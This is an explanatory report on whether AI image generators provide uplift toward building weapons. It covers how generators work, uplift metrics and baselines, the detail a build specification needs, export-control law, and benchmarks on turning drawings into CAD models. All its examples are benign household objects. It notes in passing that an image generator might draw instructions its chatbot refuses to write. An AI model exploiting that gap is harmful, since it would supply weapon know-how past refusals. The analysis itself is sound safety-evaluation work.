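# Can AI image generators give usable instructions for building weapons?

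## What image generators produce, and what counts as uplift

An image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written request, sometimes with reference pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of its newest image model, reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week. Some of those are instructional images, meaning diagrams, infographics or sequences of panels that show someone how to do something. For example, a person can ask for six numbered drawings that show how to assemble a bookshelf and get them within a minute or so.

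The same ability raises a safety question, which developers saw early. When OpenAI launched a much-improved generator in March 2025, it warned that without safety controls the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons" (OpenAI, 2025). Others hold that pictures are a poor way to convey this kind of help. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the generators work and a definition of "help" strict enough to test.

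### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise, which looks like television static, to millions of captioned pictures and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. The amount of noise ranges from very little to so much that only static is visible. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure static, estimates the noise in it, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats the process, often for dozens of steps, until a clean picture remains. A second network, the text encoder, turns the written request into lists of numbers. The noise estimates depend on these numbers at every step, which steers the picture toward the request.

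This procedure never requires a plan of the bookshelf, and the network has no parts list or measurements. It produces pixels that resemble those in pictures with similar captions. That is enough for a convincing depiction (a picture that shows what an object looks like), but it doesn't guarantee that the shelf would stand up if someone built it.

Early diffusion models were also bad at rendering text. Words on a shop sign, for example, came out misspelled or with misshapen letters. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette et al., 2022) traced much of the problem to the text encoder. Most language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or chunks of words, each replaced by an ID number. The ID for "shelf" carries no record of its five letters. The team tested T5-XXL, the encoder in Google's Imagen generator, by training a model to spell words from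 the encoder's output. The model correctly spelled 66 percent of the most common English words with T5-XXL, and 98 percent with ByT5, an encoder that processes text byte by byte.

The researchers then trained image generators with both kinds of encoder and had them draw signs bearing a given word. The generators whose encoders processed individual letters beat competing models by more than 30 percentage points on rare words. A shortage of examples was probably not the main problem, since about 71 percent of a random sample of 100 training pictures contained text. Larger models also spelled better. PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99 percent of the English test words correctly even though it processes tokens rather than letters, but no image generator of the time had an encoder close to that size.

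Garbled lettering had identifiable causes, and developers have since removed most of it. *TextPecker* (2026) reports that recent generators have substantial ability to write text without any special machinery for letter shapes, but still finds distorted, blurred and missing characters. These errors matter more in instructional images than on a poster, because a reader can guess a smudged word from the words around it but can't work out a smudged screw length that way.

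### Native image generation

Until 2025, the image generator in a chatbot was usually a separate model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes DALL·E 3 as a model that takes a text prompt and returns an image, and which OpenAI added to ChatGPT as a component. The chatbot rewrote the user's request and sent the new wording to DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 did not receive anything else the language model had learned about the subject of the request, such as bookshelves.

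Native image generation means image output built into, or directly based on, a general language model, so the images can draw on what the model has learned. OpenAI switched to this approach with GPT-4o in March 2025. According to *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on online images and text together, and it could handle 10 to 20 distinct objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with 5 to 8. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says the generator could also reliably put text into images and take images as inputs. One of OpenAI's launch examples was a realistic photograph of a glass whiteboard covered in handwriting, which listed "next-level text rendering" as an advantage of modelling text, pixels and sound together.

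A "native" image generator may still use diffusion. The best outside guess about GPT-4o, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that the language model produces a rough image patch by patch, from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then refines that draft instead of starting from random noise. If so, a single model now both reads the request and controls the picture. In older systems, one model handed the request to another, which caused well-known errors such as drawing elephants when users had asked for a picture without them.

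Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is also based on a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. In human comparisons scored on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), it reached 1198 for text rendering, against 997 for Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about three in four of those comparisons. For infographics, the scores were 1268 and 1162. These ratings are relative to other generators, so a model can score well and still make many mistakes. The same card lists blurry small text, trouble with long paragraphs, occasional confusion of left and right, and limited 3D reasoning, all of which would spoil a set of assembly drawings.

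Image generators next gained web search and explicit reasoning. Google had search first. It ran the November 2025 comparisons with search switched on, and in February 2026 its *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* introduced a faster model that uses pictures from the web as references. OpenAI followed in April 2026. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request before drawing, uses live search results and can make several images from one prompt. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* described this planning stage as the main novelty. OpenAI wanted professional customers, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) reported that the company promised accurate, complex charts and scientific diagrams.

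For instructional images, the ability to search matters more than sharper lettering, because a generator that can search is no longer limited to what it learned in training. It can, at least in principle, find the manufacturer's manual for a particular bookshelf and redraw it. It can also spread the steps over a series of matching panels.

Image generators can now produce pages of writing as well as depictions. The clearest example is a September 2026 test described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The company took question sets written for language models and had its image model answer them inside a picture, with the working and the final answer both drawn as text. Graders then marked the answer as it appeared in the image.

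### Pictures as output and photographs as input

Arguments about images and dangerous know-how often fail to distinguish between three uses of AI. In the earlier bookshelf example, someone can ask for a drawing of how the parts fit, in which case the picture is the output. They can also photograph a half-built shelf and ask why it wobbles. The photograph is then the input, and the answer is text from a chatbot that may not be able to draw. Finally, they can get a written explanation of a drawing or photograph, including a drawing the AI has just made.

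Current products blur these lines. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, the specification page for Nano Banana 2, lists text, images and PDF files as inputs and both images and text as outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promotes reference photographs and rough sketches as starting points for a finished picture. This is still image output, because the user receives a picture.

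The distinction matters because we can learn little about one use from evidence about another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, argues that vision, video and voice will probably be essential to the kind of AI "lab assistant" that could help low-skilled people. This is a reason to worry about an AI that watches someone work and corrects them, but it isn't evidence that generated diagrams are dangerous. A careless reader could confuse the two by taking "multimodal AI" to cover both.

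### Uplift and its baseline

Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without the tool. The baseline is what the same person could already get from the web, books, videos or a text chatbot. Researchers usually have in mind a novice, someone without relevant training or experience, because an expert has less to gain from instructions.

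*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show. Access to an AI can leave people no better off, or worse off if they trust bad advice.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) turns the comparison into a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

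where HAI is how well people do with the AI and H is how well they do alone. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose 100 novices each get a flat-pack bookshelf with the maker's printed leaflet, and 80 of them build it soundly. Another 100 get the leaflet and a generated diagram that is right in every detail, and 80 of them succeed as well. Then $U = 80/80 = 1$. The diagram was flawless and added nothing, because the leaflet already held everything in it.

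Now take the leaflet away from both groups. Perhaps 50 people manage by trial and error, and 80 manage with the diagram, which gives $U = 1.6$. The picture has not changed by a single pixel. Whether it provides uplift depends on what else the builder had, and inspecting the picture can't settle that. (If the diagram had a shelf upside down and only 60 of the people with both leaflet and diagram succeeded, the ratio would be 0.75, the case for which "uplift" is a poor name.)

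The ratio is hard to interpret when success rates are low, as they are for serious weapons. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 gives the same $U$ as going from 40 in 100 to 80 in 100. If nobody succeeds alone, H is zero and a single success with the AI makes the ratio infinite, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* acknowledges. Reports should therefore give the raw success rates alongside the ratio.

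Developers also have to choose a baseline, and they often define it loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one threshold that counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools." That baseline is sensible, but the reviewers object that the company never specifies how much extra help counts as "material". Anyone who can use ChatGPT to draw can also use it to write, so a fair baseline for an image generator normally includes a text chatbot, except for anything the chatbot refuses to answer.

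Results also depend on who the novice is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends first specifying a risk model, which states who the actor is and what resources they have, and then defining uplift based on that model. With the bookshelf, a generated diagram may not help the average buyer but may greatly help one who can't read the language of the leaflet. An average over all buyers would hide that benefit. Developers already use the term "novice uplift" in their decisions. OpenAI did so in April 2026, when an expert judged a limited number of test images accurate enough that they might provide it.

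### The argument for a weak channel

An early version of the case for calm appeared with DALL·E 3. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reported that OpenAI's red team, the testers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, had found its images so inaccurate in chemistry, biology and physics that the model was simply unsuitable for such purposes. That rests everything on accuracy. A fuller argument has three premises:

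1. A picture lacks the content a builder needs.
2. Generated instructions are inaccurate.
3. Correct content adds little to the text a person can already get.

If a picture can't hold everything a builder needs, better generators won't change that. The standard for comparison is a build specification, which gives all the information needed to make an object: parts, dimensions, tolerances, materials, order of work and checks. The claim that a picture can't hold all this was much more plausible when generators could not write legible text. A bookshelf plan generated in 2022 had gibberish for labels, so it could convey information only through its shapes. A generator that prints readable dimensions and numbered steps can put anything that fits on a page into a picture, so the claim then has to rest on what generators actually include, or on skills that no page conveys. Even if the claim is true,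 it shows only that a picture is not enough by itself. An incomplete drawing could still help someone who has the assembly leaflet but can't tell which way round the back panel goes.

Errors in generated images support conclusions about particular generators at a particular date. DALL·E 3's failures in 2023 are weak evidence about a 2026 model that reasons and searches before it draws. A generator with a high average error rate could still help, because a user can ask for twenty versions and needs only one good one. However, a novice may be unable to tell which one is good.

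The claim that correct content adds little would apply even if image generators made no errors. If it holds, the marginal risk from image output is small and the text is the main concern, though the content itself can still be harmful. The claim also depends on the person being able to get the text. If a chatbot refuses to write instructions but its attached image generator will draw them, the written version counts as part of the baseline only if the person can find it elsewhere.

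## What a picture leaves out that a builder needs

When the US military wants a company to make something that another company designed, it can hand over a technical data package, the official definition of the item. *MIL-STD-31000 Technical Data Packages in Acquisition* (Windham, 2024), a US Army presentation on the standard for these packages, describes three levels of completeness. The conceptual level consists of simple sketches, artist's renderings and basic text. The developmental level is enough for prototypes, and for limited production with the original designer's help. The product level contains what "a competent manufacturer" needs to make the item. A picture of a finished object belongs at the conceptual level, so engineering practice gives the first premise some initial support.

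### What a build specification contains

At the product level, a fully defined package includes drawings, specifications and CAD models (computer files that define an object's geometry exactly). Together they give dimensions, tolerances, materials, finishes, software, quality inspections and packaging.

Even this package defines what the finished item must be and leaves the manufacturer to work out how to make it. Windham lists the belief that it explains how to make the item as a common myth. Packages may not include technical manuals either. The main exception is a manufacturing process that affects how well the item works, which the package must describe. 3D printing is a typical case. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) describes a document on the printing process and equipment that forms part of the package, and a standard from ISO/ASTM (2026) covers the information for a printed part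 from design to acceptance.

The military's package is meant for a competent manufacturer, so a novice needs more than it contains. A build specification also has to give the order of work, but some of what an experienced machinist knows is hard to put in any document.

A hand-cranked coffee grinder 300 mm tall, for example, has a vertical steel shaft, 20 mm across, that turns in a hole in the frame. The shaft has a crank at the top and a burr at the bottom. The burr is a toothed metal cone that crushes the beans against a fixed ring. Each item in the grinder's specification prevents a different failure.

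| Item | What it tells the builder | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list | Every part, with quantities and standard sizes | The builder buys screws with the wrong thread, or leaves out a washer that nobody can see from outside |
| Orthographic and section views | The shape from several sides and on the inside | The builder guesses how the frame holds the shaft |
| Dimensions | The size and position of every feature | The parts have the right shape and don't fit together |
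| Tolerances | How far each size may be off | The shaft jams in its hole, or wobbles |
| Materials and finishes | Which steel, which coating | The burr rusts, or the coating flakes into the coffee |
| Process notes | Treatments such as hardening | The burr is the right steel but goes blunt within weeks |
| Assembly order | What goes on first | The builder fixes the crank in place and then finds that a bearing should have gone on before it |
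| Inspection | What to measure, and what counts as a pass | A bad part comes to light only when the finished grinder fails |

An ordinary picture does badly on nearly every row. For instance, it can't show whether the burr has been hardened, because hardened and unhardened steel can look the same. It also shows the grinder from only one angle, with near parts larger than far ones.

Engineers avoid that distortion with orthographic views, which show an object straight on and without perspective. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), a project on turning drawings into CAD models, uses a standard set of front, top and right views, with solid lines for visible edges and dashed lines for hidden ones. A section view shows the object as if someone had sawn through it. A section view of the grinder would show the shaft, the hole and the burr together, while a builder with only a picture of the outside would have to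 infer them.

Engineering organisations treat illustrations and drawings as separate kinds of document. NASA's *Engineering Drawing Practices Volume I of II Aerospace and Ground Support Equipment* (2021), the manual for in-house projects at the Kennedy Space Center, exempts illustrations, artwork and figures in technical publications from its requirements. Leaving a bolt out of an illustration causes no problems unless someone builds from it.

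### Reading sizes off a picture

The gap is easiest to measure in sizes. Nobody can make a shaft exactly 20 mm thick. The introduction to Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 286-2* (2011), which reproduces the international standard on fits, bases the need for a standard on three facts: manufacturing is always a little inaccurate, mass-produced parts have to be interchangeable, and most features work well enough if their size falls between two limits. The difference between those limits is the tolerance.

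The right limits depend on what the parts have to do. Teaching notes from McGill University distinguish a clearance fit, in which the shaft is always smaller than the hole, from an interference fit, in which the shaft is always larger and has to be forced in. The grinder's shaft has to turn, so it needs a clearance fit. The crank needs an interference fit if it is to stay on the shaft without a screw. The difference between the two joints may be a few hundredths of a millimetre, so they would look the same in a picture.

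The default tolerance class for holes is H7, according to Wevolver's *H7 Tolerance Explained* (2026). An H7 hole is never smaller than its nominal size. For a 20 mm shaft, the hole may measure from 20.000 to 20.021 mm, a range narrower than a typical human hair.

Suppose an image generator draws the grinder so that it fills the full height of a picture 1,024 pixels tall. Each pixel then covers

$$\frac{300\ \text{mm}}{1024} \approx 0.29\ \text{mm}$$

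The shaft is about 68 pixels wide, and the tolerance on its hole is about one fourteenth of a pixel. A good hole of 20.01 mm and a sloppy one of 20.10 mm would look the same. Even if the picture were 4,096 pixels tall, one pixel would be three and a half times as wide as the tolerance. The picture would have to be more than 14,000 pixels tall for the tolerance to fill one pixel. In the tables that Standards Malaysia reproduces, the first grade wider than a pixel of the original picture is IT13, which allows 0.33 mm at this size, about sixteen times as much as H7.

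More pixels wouldn't solve the problem. In a photograph of a real grinder, software can sometimes use the shades of grey along an edge to locate it to within a fraction of a pixel. A generated picture doesn't record a real grinder, and its shades are there because they make the edge look convincing. Nobody chose the size they suggest, so measuring them more finely makes the value more precise but no more meaningful.

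The calculation also understates the problem, because it assumes the builder knows the grinder is 300 mm tall. A grinder half that size, photographed from half the distance, would produce much the same image. *Single View Metrology in the Wild* (2020) explains that this ambiguity comes from projecting a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image, and that resolving it takes extra information, such as an object of known size. *Metric-Bench* (2026) still calls the ambiguity inherent. A hand on the crank would help a little, but if the builder misjudges its size by 10 percent, the shaft comes out 2 mm too thick or too thin, nearly a hundred times the tolerance.

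Small errors also add up when parts sit end to end, which engineers call tolerance stack-up. If five parts in a row set the gap between the burr and its ring, and each may be off by 0.1 mm in either direction, a gap meant to be 0.5 mm could be anywhere from zero to 1 mm. At zero the burr scrapes the ring, and at 1 mm the coffee is far too coarse. A good designer adds an adjusting screw to correct the gap, but a builder who copies the outside of the grinder may not know what the screw is for.

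### Written dimensions

Engineers don't generally get sizes by measuring a drawing. GlobalSpec's *Shop Reference for Students and Apprentices, Second Edition* reprints the basic rules of the 1994 US standard on dimensioning, one of which forbids measuring the drawing to find a size or assuming a size it doesn't give. The only exceptions are certain templates and layouts on material that won't stretch or shrink, and even those need some written control dimensions. The US Department of Energy's training text *Dimensioning Drawings* does list measuring a scale drawing as one of two methods, alongside writing the sizes on it. ANSI's *ASME Y14.5 & ASME Y14.100 Standards* explains that dimensions in the current edition of the US standard are numerical values or mathematical expressions.

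A drawing's precision therefore comes from its labels and notes. The label "20 H7" beside a hole means that the hole must measure between 20.000 and 20.021 mm, even if the circle is drawn lopsided. The label needs only enough pixels to be legible. A single general note can set the tolerance for the other dimensions. In an example from McGill University, the note holds all metric dimensions to ±0.05 mm, so a part marked 65.00 may measure anything from 64.95 to 65.05 mm.

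A picture has plenty of room for such labels. If each line of text takes 16 pixels and each character 8, a square image of 1,024 pixels holds 64 lines of 128 characters, or roughly 1,300 words if it contains no drawing. If the grinder had a dozen parts with six dimensions each, all 72 dimensions would fit, along with the parts list and the assembly order. A user who runs out of room can ask for a second picture.

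Researchers already treat flat drawings as complete descriptions of a part's shape. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests AI agents on building CAD models, and one of its tasks supplies a drawing of a small linkage arm, 56 mm long, with a 3 mm hole at one end and a 2 mm hole at the other. The agent gets no written description and no separate list of sizes. The task would make no sense if a picture couldn't carry the geometry. (The paper reproduces this drawing cropped to its frame, which cuts off the note on general tolerances. A reader who didn't know about the note would hardly miss it, and that is one way for an incomplete drawing to pass as a complete one.)

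This reply defeats the claim that a picture can't carry enough precision, but it doesn't show that generators produce drawings anyone can build from. Two recent findings suggest that they don't, though neither settles the question. *GenOlympiad* (2026) lists a request for a plain rectangular panel, 300 units by 200 with two concentric circles at its centre, among prompts that leading image models fail. But that prompt forbids text and dimension labels, so it tests the drawn proportions, which matter least once the sizes are in writing. *DrawingsDreamer* (2026), a model built to produce engineering drawings, sometimes gives inconsistent lengths and distorted holes across its views. This is more serious, because if the front view shows a hole where the top view shows solid metal, correct labels won't tell the builder which view is right.

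Nearly all of the numbers also have to be right. If each of the grinder's 72 dimensions independently had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be $0.99^{72} \approx 0.48$. Some errors would be harmless, such as a knob 2 mm too wide. Others would stop the grinder from turning, and a novice can't tell the harmless errors from the serious ones by looking. Only testing can show how often real generators make such errors.

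Windham separates engineering data into authoritative data, which someone has validated and a manufacturer can build and inspect to, and reference data, which is for information only. A generated drawing starts out as reference data even if every label on it is correct. It can become authoritative only after someone checks it, and a person who could check all 72 dimensions probably had little need for the drawing.

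The reply also does not settle the later rows of the table. One rule that GlobalSpec reprints is that a drawing should define a part without specifying how to make it. An image generator that imitated engineering drawings perfectly would leave out the order of the work, as real drawings do. It could supply the order as numbered steps, but those would be ordinary written instructions in picture form, and the question would then be what they add to the same words from a chatbot.

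Precision matters less for some objects than for others. The Department of Energy's *Dimensioning And Tolerance Symbology Rules And Conventions* (1993) notes that the blueprint for a house usually states no tolerances, because everyone expects the carpenter to work to within an eighth to a quarter of an inch (about 3 to 6 mm). A bookshelf is similar. In a 1,024-pixel picture of a bookshelf 1,800 mm tall, one pixel covers about 1.8 mm, so a carpenter who knew the height could nearly read the other sizes off an accurate front view. A bread recipe has no geometry, and its quantities, times and temperatures fit in an infographic without losing anything. The coffee grinder example makes the first premise look stronger than it is, because a grinder is a machine with a close-fitting moving part.

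The premise therefore holds for depictions, including most captioned pictures. A drawing that labels the crank, the shaft and the burr but gives no sizes is still conceptual. The premise is weaker for instructional images that state sizes, materials and steps, because the format doesn't prevent a generator from including those details.

### When a picture counts as technical data

US export law had to draw the same distinction long before image generators existed, because it restricts information about military equipment as well as the equipment itself. The main rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), call this information "technical data". eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines it as information "required" for designing, making, assembling, operating, testing, maintaining, repairing or modifying defence articles. Blueprints, drawings and photographs can all qualify.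 The definition excludes general engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information about what an item does, and general descriptions of a system.

Whether a picture counts therefore depends on the information in it. If the rules covered coffee grinders, a catalogue photograph would almost certainly not qualify, but a drawing of the frame with its hole marked "20 H7" probably would. But the legal threshold is well below a full build specification. Information required for repair or assembly is enough, so a drawing of a single part could qualify even though nobody could build the whole item from it.

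A separate set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations, covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Their definition of "technology", which appears in DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, also includes photographs, diagrams, CAD files and "information revealed through visual inspection". Showing someone an object can therefore count as sharing "technology" if what they see is necessary for producing it.

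Honeywell agreed in 2021 to pay $13 million to settle allegations that it had illegally sent technical drawings to China. Selinger's *Honeywell to pay USD13 million to settle alleged export violations* reported that, according to the State Department, the material included engineering prints with "dimensions, geometries, and layouts for manufacturing castings and finished parts". A depiction leaves out these details.

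Photographs are harder to classify. A note from the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) describes State Department guidance about pictures of military aircraft, including two stealth models, that an exporter had downloaded from a public website. The department said that being on the internet did not automatically put the pictures in the public domain as ITAR defines it, so any that revealed technical data could still be controlled. The firm added that not every photograph of a defence article reveals technical data.

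AI output fits awkwardly into this scheme. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definitions depend on content, so information can be controlled whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. The Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked models from four US developers straightforward questions, and every model gave information in at least one category of defence article that would probably qualify as technical data. Nobody tested the answers by building anything. The article accepts that much AI output repeats public information and so will often escape control. But it argues that the public-domain exclusion doesn't always apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not publication. When the article appeared, neither of the responsible agencies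 had issued authoritative guidance on AI output. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond output and treated access to certain Anthropic models as an export in itself, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called novel.

A picture's legal status is a poor guide to uplift, though, because it depends on what the picture contains and not on what a builder could already find elsewhere. The aircraft photographs could be subject to control even though anyone could see them online, so another copy would have given a builder nothing new. Errors also complicate the legal question, because a drawing of a defence article with the wrong dimensions looks like technical data, but it is hard to see how a wrong dimension could be "required" for manufacturing anything.

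## Recognising an object and working out how to build it

A chatbot can name a wall clock in a photograph, and an image generator can draw a convincing one, without any information about what turns the hands.

Recognition maps many appearances to one label. Pictures of clocks differ in colour, numerals, lighting and camera angle, and a model that labels them all "wall clock" can ignore most of those differences. Someone building a clock from its appearance has to choose one of the many designs that could produce it. The same dial could hide a battery-powered quartz movement, a spring and pendulum, or a motor that runs on mains electricity.

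Even a builder who knows that the clock has gears can't read them off the front. The minute hand has to turn 12 times for each turn of the hour hand, and a common way to do this uses two pairs of gears whose ratios multiply to 12. These two sets of tooth counts both work:

$$\frac{36}{12} \times \frac{40}{10} = 3 \times 4 = 12 \qquad\qquad \frac{48}{12} \times \frac{30}{10} = 4 \times 3 = 12$$

The two clocks look identical from the front. Someone who watched the hands could work out the 12-to-1 ratio, but not the tooth counts. The gear choices also depend on each other. If a builder takes the first pair of gears from one design and the second pair from the other, the ratio is $3 \times 3 = 9$, and the hour hand goes round every nine hours instead of every 12.

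If a clock had ten hidden features with four plausible options each, about a million combinations ($4^{10}$) would have the same face, and most of them might not work. This gap between recognising an object and working out how to build it is a reason to doubt that an image generator that can draw a realistic weapon also has a design for one. No single experiment measures the whole gap, but researchers have tested several of the steps between a picture and a plan.

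### Matching a part to its drawing

Clocks are easy to name partly because models have seen so many. Recognition is harder when a part has no familiar name and only its shape identifies it. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 29,925 computer-generated machine parts. Each part had a line drawing and a shaded picture from each of six directions, and models had to match the drawings to the pictures.

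One test used image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. For each drawing, the software searched 10,000 parts for the right one. The best encoder ranked it first 65 percent of the time when the software was given which drawing and picture showed the same side, and 43 percent when it wasn't. Guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries, so these are strong results. However, crudely comparing filled-in outlines reached 49 percent with the sides matched up, so much of the success needed only the outside shape.

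In another test, six chatbots that accept images had to say whether a front drawing and a shaded picture showed the same part. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 52 and 67 percent. Some models mostly gave one answer. Mistral Small, for example, rejected 98 percent of the mismatched pairs but also 91 percent of the matching ones. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 98 percent of matching pairs when the picture showed the part's right side but only 46 percent when it showed the top. No model improved significantly when told to reason step by step about how the drawing would look from the other direction.

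These scores probably understate the models' ability. A front drawing and a top view share only their left-to-right measurements, so even a perfect reader might be unable to tell whether some pairs match. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026 either. When a drawing and four candidate pictures all showed the same side, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The models had the most trouble relating one view of a part to another, which people must do constantly when they draw up plans from a picture.

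### Going from one view to several

*DrawingsDreamer* comes closer to drawing up plans. In one task, a language model is given a single angled view of a part and has to produce the matching front, right and top views. The parts come from a collection of 178,238 CAD models. The input is a list of coordinates, so the model doesn't have to find the edges first, as it would with a photograph.

The 3-billion-parameter version of DrawingsDreamer chose the right drawing command, such as a line or a curve, about 90 percent of the time, and 81 percent of its numbers were within the permitted error. GPT-4o, already an old model by then, scored 46 and 36 percent on the same measures after seeing five worked examples. The 7-billion-parameter version of DrawingsDreamer got 85 percent of its numbers within the permitted error, which still left about one in seven wrong.

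Some of the errors would ruin a machine. The model may leave out one hole from a set of identical ones, or add a slot that the part doesn't have. Thin and elongated parts are especially difficult, because a slight shift in one view can make it disagree greatly with another. The model also places every point on a grid of 256 steps. On a clock 300 mm across, one step is at least 1.2 mm, and the model doesn't write dimensions to make up for the coarse grid.

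### Going from three views to a solid part

*Ortho2CAD* gives a model three views of a part and has it write a short program that builds the part in CAD software, producing an editable 3D file. Most of the drawings label only the part's overall width, height and depth, so the model has to estimate the other dimensions from the proportions. For a tube, for example, the drawing shows the outer diameter and the model has to work out the inner one.

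The score is intersection over union, or IoU, which measures how well the generated solid overlaps the correct one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{volume inside both solids}}{\text{volume inside at least one of them}}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a program that fails to produce a solid scores 0. The software rescales and aligns the solids before scoring them, so a part with the right shape loses no points for being the wrong size.

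The best results came from letting GPT-5.5 revise its work. Whenever its program failed to run, the model repaired it. The software then drew three views of the finished part, and the model compared these with the original drawing and rewrote the program. After two rounds, the model chose its best attempt. Each row of the table covers 100 test parts.

| Test parts | Small open model (Qwen3VL 8B) | GPT-5.5, one attempt | GPT-5.5 with revision |
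|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD (designed by people, simple operations) | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ZeroToCAD1m (computer-generated, more complex) | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fusion 360 (designed by people) | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Fusion 360 with dimensions added by hand | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Every model did worse on the drawings in the last row than on those in the row above, even though the last row's drawings contain more information. *Ortho2CAD* suggests that the strongest models sometimes mistook dimension lines for edges of the part.

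The scores have risen since. In November 2026, *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of models and agent software on Ortho2CAD parts. The average overlap was between 0.93 and 0.97, counting only the attempts that produced a valid solid. Current AI can usually recover nearly all of a simple part's volume from three good views.

On 20 harder parts, Qwen3.8-max averaged 0.52. It made eight attempts at each part, and always choosing the best one would have raised the average to 0.72. Software that chose the attempt closest to the input drawing reached only 0.53. The model often produced a good version, but automatic comparison with the correct drawing mostly failed to find it. A user who asks for twenty versions may likewise struggle to pick out the good one.

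Much of the hard work is also done before Ortho2CAD begins, because the dashed lines in its drawings show internal features that a photograph of a clock face doesn't. Chen and colleagues point out that even three such views don't always fully determine an object's shape. Internal cavities and holes that change width partway through can appear only as overlapping dashed lines, which is why engineers add section views.

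### Small errors and high scores

A high IoU can hide a part that doesn't work. Consider a square metal plate, 100 mm on each side, that holds the gears of a clock. It has one hole, 2 mm across, for an axle. A model copies the plate perfectly but drills the hole in the wrong place. The thickness cancels out, so areas are enough for the calculation. Each hole has an area of $\pi$ mm², and the two plates differ only at the two holes:

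$$\text{IoU} = \frac{10{,}000 - 2\pi}{10{,}000} \approx 0.9994$$

The copy is 99.94 percent right by volume, and the gears won't mesh.

Chen and colleagues worked out how quickly different scores become less sensitive to such errors as the errors get smaller. If a misplaced feature shrinks to half its size in every direction, its effect on IoU falls to an eighth. Its effect on their own score, DrawScore, falls only to a half, because DrawScore compares lines. DrawScore draws both solids from three sides, with visible and hidden edges, measures how closely the lines coincide, and reports the score for the worst view. Averaging the three views would understate some serious mistakes. For example, a square hole looks the same as a round hole of equal width from two of the three sides.

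The team applied both scores to 1,188 generated parts. Of the 1,007 with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 (19 percent) scored below 0.95 on DrawScore. Of the 827 that scored at least 0.95 on DrawScore, only 10 had an IoU below 0.95. The AI systems usually got the bulk of a part right first, and the remaining mistakes were in details such as holes and slots.

DrawScore's tolerance is loose by workshop standards. It is 0.5 percent of the part's diagonal, or about 0.7 mm for the clock plate, which is far too coarse for a close fit. None of these tests covers materials, assembly order or the other contents of a build specification, so even with a perfect score, a builder would have only the shape.

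### Producing without understanding

The argument so far treats producing a design as harder than recognising the object. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, propose that generative models can be better at producing things than at understanding them. People usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it. A model trains directly on expert work, so it may learn to imitate the result without the understanding. In symbols, with $g$ for the quality of what someone produces and $u$ for their score on a test of understanding,

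$$g_{\text{human}} = g_{\text{model}} \;\Rightarrow\; u_{\text{human}} - u_{\text{model}} > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large margin. If a person and a model do equally good work, the person should understand it better.

The researchers tested understanding by having models pick the right answer from a list and answer questions about generated content. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced better answers than people did but was worse at choosing the right one. The models had particular trouble spotting subtle mistakes. In one summarising task, GPT-4 chose the correct summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

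The evidence for images is weaker. Midjourney drew the pictures and other models took the recognition test, so no single model took both tests. The researchers also assumed, reasonably, that ordinary people draw worse than Midjourney. The AI scores alone followed the usual order, with the recognition models choosing the right picture more often than Midjourney drew one that met the request, so the paradox in images depends on comparing models with people.

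The paradox does weaken one version of the recognition–reconstruction gap, which holds that a model must understand how a clock works before it can draw a correct mechanism. A model that can't explain a gear train might still reproduce one from its training data, so failing a quiz about clocks is weak evidence that it can't draw a working clock. But the paradox also gives a reason to distrust the drawing, because a model that is poor at telling a correct answer from a subtly wrong one will be poor at finding a bad gear in its own diagram.

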